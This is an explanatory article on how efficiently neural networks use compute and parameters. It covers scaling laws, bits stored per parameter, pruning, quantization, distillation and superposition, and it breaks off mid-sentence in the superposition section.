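# How inefficient neural networks are, and how much more intelligence a unit of compute could yield

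## What efficiency means and how it is measured

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted by an automatic procedure, rather than on rules written by a programmer. Nearly all current AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks. A network's efficiency is the capability it yields for a given amount of memory, data or computation. Since the early 2010s, the computation developers need to reach any given level of capability has kept falling, and forecasters disagree about how far this can go. The answer matters because a better training method works on existing machines, while new chips and power stations take years to build.

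### Networks, training and FLOP

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its own stored numbers, called parameters, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing every negative sum with zero. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next.

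Training sets the parameters, which start at random values. The network computes probabilities for each next token in a passage of text. The training procedure compares these with the tokens that appear in the text, calculates which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The usual measure of the error is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct token, averaged over a body of text and expressed in units called nats. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens. After training, running the network on new text uses computation but does not change the parameters.

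The unit of computation is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers (FLOP/s is the number of them per second). In a dense network, where every token passes through every parameter, each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so running a network of N parameters costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training adds a backward pass, the step that works out the changes, and this costs about twice as much again. Total training compute C for a network of N parameters and D training tokens is therefore about

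C = 6ND.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this rule with a full count of the operations in six networks. The full count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the rule's figure.

### Four efficiencies

A network's efficiency may mean any of four ratios. Capability per parameter determines how much memory a given skill takes up. Capability per operation at run time determines how much computation each answer takes. Capability per training example, or sample efficiency, matters most where data is scarce. Forecasts of AI progress mostly concern capability per unit of training compute. In a dense network, the number of parameters fixes the number of operations per token, but other designs separate the two. In a mixture of experts, for example, each token passes through only a few of many blocks of parameters, so the network does little computation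 per token for its size but takes up a lot of memory for its capability.

A single change of method can improve some of these ratios and worsen another. DeepMind's 2021 language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had only 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla performed better per parameter and per unit of training compute, and needed about a quarter of the compute to run, but it performed worse per token of training text because it used nearly five times as much. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a newer optimiser (the algorithm that applies the changes to the parameters) and a slightly different tokeniser, and the team could afford only this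 one pair of runs at full scale. Still, Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test, and also outperformed larger models from other laboratories.

### The Chinchilla scaling law

Chinchilla's proportions came from a formula. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the final loss L with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^a is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on only D tokens. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

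With C = 6ND, a developer on a fixed budget who makes the network 1% larger must train it on about 1% less text. The parameter penalty then shrinks by about a percent of itself, and the data penalty grows by about b percent of itself. The best split is the point at which the two changes cancel:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b.

For a compute budget C, the loss is lowest when N grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and D grows as C^(a/(a+b)). Since a and b are close, both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a developer with four times the budget should roughly double each. For Gopher, the published constants give a parameter penalty of 0.05 nats and a data penalty of 0.25 nats, so a smaller model trained on more text would have made better use of the same compute.

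The form of the law has proved more reliable than its constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again, obtaining E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper added to the error. The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, which contradicts both the 20 used to train Chinchilla and the results of the 2022 paper's two other methods. The new constants give about 20, but they are still imprecise (the standard error on B is 1293), so any figure computed from them is approximate.

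The re-fitted formula also shows what the four efficiencies cost in terms of one another. By simple arithmetic on its constants, the following three networks should all reach Chinchilla's loss, 1.97 nats:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP per token at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion | 0.54 trillion | 9.1 × 10^23 | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
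| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 0.7 × 10^11 |

The largest network trains on well under half as much text as Chinchilla, but needs 50% more training compute and four times as much compute to run. The smallest needs 30% more training compute than Chinchilla and half as much compute for each later use, so a company with hundreds of millions of users will want that one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimizing training loss on a fixed training budget, and that developers deliberately use far more to get small models that are cheap to run. Extra training compute may therefore be worthwhile if it reduces the amount of text needed or the compute per use.

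### Effective compute

Researchers put all software improvements on one scale by converting them into compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, illustrates this with a graph of capability against training compute. For a given method, the line rises because more compute brings more capability. A better method or better data shifts the line to the left, because the same capability takes less compute. The factor by which the required compute falls is the compute efficiency gain, and effective compute is that factor times the compute used. A developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of a reference year has 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

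This works neatly only if the old and new lines are parallel, and with Chinchilla's rebalancing they are not. On the re-fitted constants, a well-proportioned network would reach Gopher's loss of 2.00 nats on about half of Gopher's compute, a gain of two. Reaching Chinchilla's loss in the older way, by enlarging the network and leaving the text at the then customary 300 billion tokens, would take some 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute. No amount of compute would bring the loss below 1.95 nats in the older way, because the data penalty alone is too large. These sizes lie far outside the range of the fitted networks, so the figures show the shape of the effect more than its amount. The gain from the same innovation is therefore twofold, nearly sevenfold or unlimited, depending on the level of capability at which one measures it. Methods whose gain grows with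 compute in this way are called scale-dependent innovations, and they make any single figure for software progress hard to interpret.

### Room downward and room upward

A developer can use an efficiency gain to reach an existing capability with less compute or a higher capability with the same compute. The room downward is how much further the compute needed for a given capability could fall, and the room upward is how much further the capability reached with a given amount of compute could rise. GovAI's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* describes both uses. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because hardware and software both improved. Falling costs let small groups reproduce what only large investors could do before, and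 let large investors move on to something new.

There can be much room to cut the compute needed for a given result but little room to improve the result from a given amount of compute, partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. On the re-fitted law, ten times more compute, well spent, removes only about a third of the loss above E. Halving the compute needed for Gopher's loss therefore corresponds, at Gopher's own budget, to a fall of roughly 0.03 nats. That fall may still matter, since it went with a rise of 7.6 points on MMLU, and returns to compute may diminish less on practical tasks than they do on loss.

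A second reason is distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example cited in the Epoch AI essay, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. This more than thirtyfold reduction depended on BERT already existing. If the largest model so far took 10^25 FLOP, distillation may reproduce it with far less, but it doesn't give anyone with 10^25 FLOP a better model than the original. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis of language models from 2023 to 2025, adds that once someone achieves a capability, everyone else knows it is possible and can sometimes learn how to achieve it.

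Conversely, a method with a steeper curve may save almost no compute in matching the capabilities of small models, yet achieve levels that older methods could not reach on any realistic budget.

It is easier to measure how much less compute a given capability now needs than how much more capability a given amount of compute now yields. An analyst can observe past savings directly, from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. To measure gains in capability, the analyst has to know what last year's methods would have achieved with this year's compute, and usually nobody ran that experiment. The common substitute is to train a family of small networks with the old methods and extrapolate. The best-documented gains are therefore the least informative about how far the frontier can move.

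### Inefficient compared with what

A network is inefficient only relative to some standard, and the choice of standard can change the conclusion. The easiest standard is an earlier network. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, partly through fewer passes over the training images and partly through fewer operations per pass. But AlexNet was trained for longer than necessary, and the same calculation would have given 30-fold if its training had stopped after 62 passes. This kind of comparison shows how much waste has been removed, which depends on how wasteful the earlier network was. It doesn't show how much waste remains.

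The human brain is a more demanding standard. It shows that a physical system can learn a great deal from little data and energy. However, estimates of its computing power vary enormously, and it isn't necessarily the best possible learner.

Some mathematical bounds hold for any network of a certain kind. E in the Chinchilla law is one in principle, but the two fits give it values of 1.69 and 1.82. That difference is almost as large as the gap between Chinchilla's loss and the higher value, so the amount of room left is uncertain. The exponents give another bound. Hoffmann and colleagues note that, for the usual type of training method, theory allows the data penalty to shrink as fast as 1/D^0.5. Halving the penalty would then take four times as much text, compared with about twelve times as much at their fitted exponent of 0.28. They concluded that future methods should aim to raise the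 exponents. The benefit of doing so would grow with scale.

### The dispute

Some forecasters think software efficiency still has vast room to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, estimates that better software could raise effective compute on fixed hardware by about 12 orders of magnitude (OOMs, factors of ten), or a trillionfold. Others expect gains to stall unless compute or data grows as well. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, so researchers could not simply find them on small models and scale them up. The newsletter essay falls between these views. It offers a guess that software efficiency has lately improved about tenfold a year, but attributes much of this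 to better data and growth in training compute, and leans towards expecting a bottleneck. The disagreement is partly about facts that nobody has measured well, and partly the result of treating savings on old capabilities as evidence about new ones.

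## How much parameters store and how many can be removed

Researchers test how well a network uses its parameters in two ways. They fill it with data of known size and measure how much it retains, or they remove parts of a trained network until it fails. The results seem to conflict, because parameters hold a fair share of the information they could hold, yet researchers can often remove half of them with little harm.

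### Capacity for random text

A network may reproduce a passage because it has memorized it or because the passage is predictable. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, ruled out the second explanation by training networks on text with no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each sequence carried 704 bits.

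After training, they calculated how many bits it would take to write the data down with the network's help. If the network gives the correct token a probability q, that token costs −log2 q bits. This is 11 bits for a network that has learned nothing and close to zero for one that has memorized the token. The amount stored is the total saving:

stored bits = sum over all tokens of (11 + log2 q).

The networks were small transformers (the standard design for language models) with one to eight layers and roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters. The team trained each network on datasets of increasing size, for a million steps per dataset. The amount stored rose with dataset size and then levelled off, and the team took the plateau as the network's capacity. A network with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Capacity was nearly proportional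 to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter, although individual networks ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best parameter values.

Most of these runs kept each parameter as a 16-bit number. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Stored data therefore takes up about 22% of the physical bits at the lower precision and 12% at the higher. The extra bits store almost no data, but they may still help during training, when many tiny changes have to add up.

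At 3.6 bits each, the parameters of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model can hold 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which Morris and colleagues put at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. That is under half a byte per token, which is too little for raw text but about right for strongly compressed text, the fairer comparison. The model cannot hold all of its training text, so most of what it keeps must be patterns that many documents share.

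Experiments on real web text support this. Networks memorized individual passages until their capacity was full, and their predictions on new text began to improve only after that. When the training set was large enough and had no duplicates, a network could complete passages from it no more often than passages it had never seen. A modern language model trains on far more text than it could memorize, so its parameters are unlikely to be unused for lack of data to store.

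### Capacity for facts

Unlike random strings, useful knowledge has to be retrievable when someone asks for it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured networks' capacity for facts by training them on English sentences about invented people, built from varied templates. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all drawn at random, and a work city determined by the employer. Because the attributes were random, their information content is easy to compute. There were 67,200 possible birth dates (16.0 bits), 200 cities (7.6), 300 universities (8.2), 100 majors (6.6) and 263 employers (8.0). With one more bit for the pronoun, this makes about 48 bits per person, plus a few for the name.

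Networks of many shapes and sizes stored 2 bits of such knowledge per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters could hold the facts about some 3.7 million of these people. When each fact appeared 100 times, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a network with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

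Song and Ye (2026) also used random data but measured a much lower capacity, 0.785 bits per parameter. Their paper, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, studies when networks memorize and when they find general rules.

| Experiment | What the network had to store | Presentations of each item | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, with every token counted | Tens of thousands, for a network near capacity | 3.5 to 3.6 |
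| Allen-Zhu and Li | Attributes of invented people | 1,000 | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Attributes of invented people | 100 | 1 |
| Song and Ye | One random label per example | Up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

Nobody has run a controlled comparison to measure how much each cause contributes to these gaps, but differences between the experiments suggest some causes. The networks that learned biographies also had to learn the sentences and connect each attribute to a name, and they saw each item far less often than the networks that learned random strings. Song and Ye counted only a single label of about 7 bits, although the network had to tell thousands of random inputs apart to produce it. They also trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and with dropout, which randomly switches off some internal values. Both discourage memorization, and Allen-Zhu and Li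 had turned dropout off. Song and Ye's networks in this test also had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Song and Ye describe their figure as what their training achieved on the datasets they tried, and don't claim that it is the most the architecture could store.

These experiments leave limited room for packing facts more tightly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that networks kept their full 2 bits per parameter when they rounded each parameter to 8 bits after training. A perfect code could use all 8 bits, so it could store at most four times as much. Forethought's estimate of how far software could improve is a trillionfold gain, and most of that would have to come from somewhere else.

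More waste seems to come from what the parameters store. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, networks stored 20 times less useful knowledge when seven of every eight training tokens were junk and each fact was presented 100 times. With 1,000 presentations per fact, they stored only 1.3 times less. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia article, reduced the twentyfold loss to twofold. The networks learned to prioritize the marked text without being told it was useful.

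### Whether small models can catch up on facts

If 2 bits per parameter is close to a practical limit, newer small models should be no better than older ones at recalling obscure facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested this with 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, on subjects such as the founding years of minor institutions and the specialities of little-cited computer scientists. It tested 93 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size alone explained 91% of the variation. For mixtures of experts, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li similarly found that a mixture of 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity while using 8.8% of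 its parameters at a time.

Li then looked for progress over time among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026. If the number of parameters needed for the same knowledge had halved every three and a half months, scores at a fixed size would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. At the fitted slope, the central estimate is equivalent to 27% more parameters a year, and the top of the interval to about 84% more. Li concludes that factual capacity does not compress, which is a little too strong, because the data rule out anything like tenfold progress a year but are compatible with slow progress.

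Sturb and LawrenceC checked an earlier version of the study in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026). They thought the core idea was sound, but found that a scoring rule inflated the results of small models and that about 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Li's revision drops the rule and 89 of the questions, and the fit barely changes. But refusals still count as ignorance, and several of the models used to grade how obscure the questions are also appear in the fitted sample. The flat trend may also partly reflect what developers choose to teach their models. A commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post doubts that developers benefit from training on very obscure knowledge.

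*Neurograf v1* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison of sizes. It describes five Romanian-first language models with 160 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest received 791 training tokens per parameter and the largest only 22, which means that all five saw roughly 130 billion tokens. Accuracy on 1,000 factual questions rose by 19.6 points per tenfold increase in size. This is good evidence that size matters when the text is the same, but weaker evidence that a small model would stall if it had much more text.

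Small models already recall common facts about as well as large ones. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compared 31 models and found that recall generally rises with size but varies a lot between model families. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled 85% or more of the capitals and official languages in its test. Size matters mainly for rare facts, which a model has less need to store if it can use a search engine.

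### Removing weights

Pruning deletes parameters from a trained network. The simplest method removes the parameters closest to zero. Better methods estimate how much each deletion would change the network's output and adjust the remaining parameters to compensate. Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) removed 50 to 60% of the parameters in language models that had about 175 billion, in a single pass, without retraining and with little loss of accuracy.

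Deleting scattered parameters saves computation only on hardware that can skip zeros, so other methods delete whole components. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tested three older models, including GPT-2 XL from 2019, by deleting attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed the same or improved when the deleted heads were chosen because they had little effect as the model processed a sample of such text. (Perplexity is the loss expressed as a number of equally likely tokens, and lower is better.) Deleting heads at random raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 10 to 147.

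A good part of these networks was therefore dispensable as measured by perplexity, but only if that part was carefully chosen. The pruned models could recite fewer passages from their training data word for word, so deleting the heads had evidently caused a loss that the perplexity test did not detect.

### Removing digits

Quantization keeps every parameter but rounds it to one of 256 levels at 8 bits or 16 at 4 bits. This makes a model smaller, and also faster to run, since reading parameters from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Allen-Zhu and Li found that their networks lost no capacity for knowledge at 8 bits, but at 4 bits capacity dropped from 2 bits per parameter to 0.7. A byte of memory therefore holds 2 bits of knowledge at 8-bit precision and only 1.4 at 4-bit precision, even though twice as many parameters fit into it. Going from 8 bits to 4 halves a network's size,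 but a network already full of facts would lose more than half of them.

In general, how much a network already stores seems to affect how well it tolerates compression. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained hundreds of language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters at various precisions and measured how much their loss rose after quantization. The increase grew with the number of training tokens, shrank with the number of parameters and fell exponentially with the number of bits kept. At low precision, a model trained on enough text ended up worse after quantization than the same model trained on less. More training stores more information in each parameter, which presumably leaves less precision to spare. This is a problem for developers, who most want to compress the small models they train on unusually large amounts of text.

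Ordinary tests may miss knowledge lost to compression. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that aggressively quantized small models still write rare words that they can no longer define. A fluent answer from a compressed model is therefore poor evidence that it has kept its knowledge.

### Removing layers

Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to a running representation of the text. If a block of layers barely changes that representation, it should be possible to remove the block and connect the layers on either side. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues searched for the block that changed the representation least, deleted it, and briefly retrained the model to repair the damage. The best blocks to delete were mostly in the later part of the network.

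The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 could have close to half of its layers removed before its scores on multiple-choice questions collapsed. In some other model families, scores collapsed after only a fifth of the layers were removed. Until then the scores barely changed, but the loss on ordinary text rose steadily with each layer removed. Multiple-choice scores don't reflect a small deterioration in every prediction, so the layers are less redundant than those scores suggest. Some later designs are built to exploit the similarity between layers. Looped models, for example, pass the text through the same layers several times.

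### Distillation

Pruning and quantization edit an existing network, whereas distillation trains a new, smaller one to imitate it. In ordinary training, the only feedback at each position is which token came next. In distillation, the large model, called the teacher, supplies its probabilities for every possible token. If the text reads "the capital of Australia is", the small model, called the student, learns that "Canberra" is likely and that "Sydney" is a more plausible mistake than "banana". The student gets more information from each token, so it needs fewer tokens.

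Sanh, Debut and colleagues at Hugging Face introduced DistilBERT, the example from the previous section, in 2019. It has 6 layers and 66 million parameters, compared with BERT's 12 layers and 110 million. The team started with every second layer of BERT and then trained DistilBERT on BERT's probabilities. DistilBERT ran 60% faster than BERT with 40% fewer parameters, a much smaller reduction than the saving in training compute. Calculating such savings without counting the compute used to train the teacher, in this case BERT, distorts many later estimates of software progress.

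Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that distillation beats ordinary training if the teacher already exists or will serve many students, and if the student's training budget is below a level that rises with the student's size. With enough text, ordinary training catches up. A developer who would have to train a teacher for only one student would do better to train the small model directly. An overly strong teacher can produce a worse student, because the student is too small to imitate it. Distillation thus lets a small network reach its performance limit sooner, but there is little evidence that it raises that limit.

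### A visual model with 10,000 parameters

These methods can usually shrink a general language model by a factor of two to four before the damage becomes serious. On a narrow task, the factor can be in the thousands. KIOS's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026), a radio news report on a paper in *Nature*, describes a model of V4, an area of the visual cortex whose neurons respond to colours, textures and curves. Ben Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and his colleagues started with a 60-million-parameter model that used data from macaques. They removed redundant parts and applied statistical techniques like those used to compress digital photographs, which left a model with 10,000 parameters that performed nearly as well.

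This 6,000-fold reduction is possible because the task requires very little stored information. Some V4 neurons respond to strong edges and curves, others to small dots, and a short calculation can capture such preferences. But a language model has to cover many skills and millions of unrelated facts, and it can't calculate a fact like a founding year from other knowledge. At 2 bits per parameter, 10,000 parameters could hold the details of only about 300 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people.

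Cowley suggests that AI systems could probably interpret images better while being smaller and simpler. Mitya Chklovskii of the Flatiron Institute, who was not involved in the work, replies that shrinking them would not be enough to match a brain, which recognizes a friend's face in any setting and from many angles. The V4 model covers only one stage of vision and does not recognize faces. It shows that a large network can be an extremely wasteful way to represent a simple function, but it gives little evidence of how wasteful a network is when it represents a complicated one.

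### The densing law

Developers have also been getting more out of each parameter without cutting down a larger network. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a model from a reference family would need to get the same test scores. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of two. They found that the highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months, a roughly elevenfold increase per year.

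The main objection is that the result depends on the benchmark. Li estimated how fast scores rose among open-weight models of a fixed size. Scores rose by about 2.0 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but by 0.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.6 on MMLU itself. On SimpleQA, which asks for isolated facts, they rose by 0.03, though only ten models had published scores. Li's explanation is that reasoning consists of procedures, which better training can make more compact, whereas facts cannot be compressed in this way.

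That fits the storage experiments, but the same pattern could also appear if training raised small models' benchmark scores more than their general capability. Developers know which benchmarks customers look at, and they can train small models on similar questions or on the answers of larger models. Benchmark questions also leak into training data. Both explanations are probably partly true, and scores on well-known benchmarks don't show how much each contributes.

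A second problem is that density ignores training compute. Llama 3 8B scores 66.6% on MMLU by Meta's figures, close to Chinchilla's 67.6%, with about a ninth of the parameters. By the 6ND rule, however, its training took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla. The ninefold gain in density means that Llama 3 8B needs far less compute to run, but training it took about 20% more.

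### Whether removable parameters were wasted

If half of a network can be removed after training, the developer might have been able to train the smaller network from the start. Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known test of this idea. They trained small image classifiers, deleted the smallest parameters, reset the remaining ones to their original random values and trained again. Sub-networks with 10 to 20% of the original parameters, and sometimes fewer, learned as fast as the full network and reached the same accuracy. The same sub-networks did worse with new random values, so their success depended on happening to start with good ones, which is why the paper compares them to winning lottery tickets.

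A small network was therefore sufficient in principle. But the only way to find the right one was to train the large network first, usually several times, so the method saved no training compute. In larger networks, resetting the remaining weights to their starting values stopped working, and researchers had to reset them to their values from early in training.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) give a more recent explanation of why training needs spare parameters. They trained simple networks on a mixture of 32 tasks, some common and some rare. Each task had features of decreasing importance, and each network had room for only N features. Training minimizes the average error, so a feature's value is its importance multiplied by its task's frequency, and the network keeps the N most valuable features.

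Suppose that one task makes up 95% of the data and another 5%, and that the features in each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's value is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, the common task's first five features are worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature is worth 0.05. A network with room for four features learns only features of the common task, although a single feature would have captured most of the rare task. It needs room for five to learn any of the rare task. Someone who later inspects the larger network could delete the common task's third and fourth features with little loss in performance and conclude that three features had been enough, but a network with room for only three would never have learned the rare task from this data.

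Huang and colleagues also found that spare capacity protects what a network has already learned. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 training steps at a time, then showed it in a burst. Narrow networks learned something from each burst but lost it as updates from the common tasks overwrote it. Wide networks had already nearly solved the common tasks, so updates from those tasks were weak and the rare skill could accumulate. The researchers saw the same pattern when they inserted new tasks into the training text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned tasks that were both rare and complex.

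The scaling law from the previous section supports the same conclusion. With its re-fitted constants, it predicts that a network with 8 billion parameters would not reach a loss below 1.99 nats however much text it was trained on, while Chinchilla reached 1.97. This prediction extrapolates well beyond the data the formula was fitted to, and power laws may not hold that far.

Spare capacity may even reduce the compute needed for training. Song and Ye measured how long networks take to memorize random labels and found that the number of passes through the data grows exponentially with the fraction of capacity that the data fills. By their formula, data that fills half of a network's capacity takes about 85 times as many passes as data that fills a tenth. The larger network has five times as many parameters, so each pass takes five times as much compute, but the total is still about 17 times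 lower. When they scored networks with dropout switched off, the number of passes fell by a factor of 2 to 14, with the largest reductions for the narrowest networks, which could shrink the saving to two- or threefold. The experiments tested only memorization in very small networks, and the formula may not hold for language models.

Unused capacity at the end of training is also useful, because developers normally go on to teach the model new skills. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that a small model forgot more during this later training if its first training had been longer, and that larger models forgot less than smaller ones with the same initial loss. Penalizing the model for drifting from its earlier predictions also helped, and prevented most of the forgetting.

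Spare parameters are therefore well justified, at least under current training methods. The small networks in Huang and colleagues' experiments had enough capacity to express each rare task, but failed to learn them because the data mixture favoured common tasks. The same paper notes that later training can often instil such tasks in a small model. A better data mixture, a teacher model or a training method that protects rare skills might let small networks learn these tasks without spare parameters. Researchers have also begun to train weight-sparse transformers, in which most parameters are zero throughout training.

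Removing this overhead would bring a modest direct gain. If a developer could train only the half of a language model's parameters that remains after pruning, from the start, on the same text and with the same result, training compute would halve by the 6ND rule, a reduction of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

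## How networks represent more features than they have neurons

A network might waste its neurons as well as its parameters. Neurons are the units of a layer, and each outputs one number (its activation) for every token. If each neuron represented a single property of the text, a layer with a few thousand neurons could represent only a few thousand properties, far fewer than a language model seems to need. In practice, many neurons respond to several unrelated properties. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap. The overlap causes errors, so it may be a flaw that a better design would avoid. It may also mean that networks already represent about as many properties as their neurons allow.

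### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". A layer with 1,000 neurons outputs 1,000 numbers, which together define an arrow in a space of 1,000 dimensions. In the usual account, each feature has its own direction in this space, and the layer's output is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known example from word representations, in which subtracting the arrow for "man" from the arrow for "king" and adding the arrow for "woman" gives roughly the arrow for "queen".

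A later layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the output with the feature's direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For directions of length one, the dot product is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Features at right angles don't interfere with each other's readings, but 1,000 dimensions allow only 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to each other. If small overlaps are acceptable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

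Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√1000, or 0.03. Suppose ten features are active at full strength and a later layer reads an eleventh, which is absent. The reading should be 0, but each active feature pushes it up or down by about 0.03. These errors partly cancel, so the total error is typically about √10 × 0.03, or 0.1. A feature that is present gives a reading near 1, so a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations above the average reading for an absent feature. With a million features in the layer, there would be about 0.3 false alarms per input. If 100 features were active instead of ten, the typical error would rise to about 0.3, and there would be about 57,000 false alarms per input. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that each input activates very few of the features.

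These figures are averages. In the worst case, the errors from k active features in m dimensions all point the same way and add up to k/√m instead of √(k/m). The width m must therefore grow roughly with k² to guarantee a correct reading for every combination of active features. In their survey of the theory, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that any linear readout needs a width nearly quadratic in k. A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activations needs a width proportional only to k, up to a logarithmic factor, but the search takes much more computation than a dot product.

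Nobody knows how many features a large model has. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that extracted about twelve million from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers who did that study thought the true number was probably orders of magnitude higher. Such counts are uncertain because the extraction methods can split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues also describe a test of feature extraction in which versions whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained versions on several common measures.

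Neurons that respond to several features are weak evidence that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Rotating perpendicular features away from the neurons' axes makes every neuron respond to a mixture of them, even though the features still don't overlap. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) cites an argument by Lecomte and colleagues that such mixtures can arise by accident in training even when the network has enough neurons for every feature.

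### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed superposition in networks small enough to draw. The input x is a list of artificial features. Each is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of the matrix W is the direction Wᵢ of feature i, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance Iᵢ.

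With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on sparsity, the fraction of the time each feature was zero. When every feature was always active, the network gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and ignored the rest. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

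The opposite pairs show why sparsity matters. Suppose two features share one dimension, the first pointing right and the second left. If only the first is active, their shared value h is positive, and ReLU restores the first and sets the second to zero. If both are active, they partly cancel and the network gets both wrong. If each is independently active on 10% of inputs, both are active on only 1%. Giving the dimension to one feature would lose the other whenever it was active, which is 10% of inputs.

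Without ReLU, the loss would have roughly this form:

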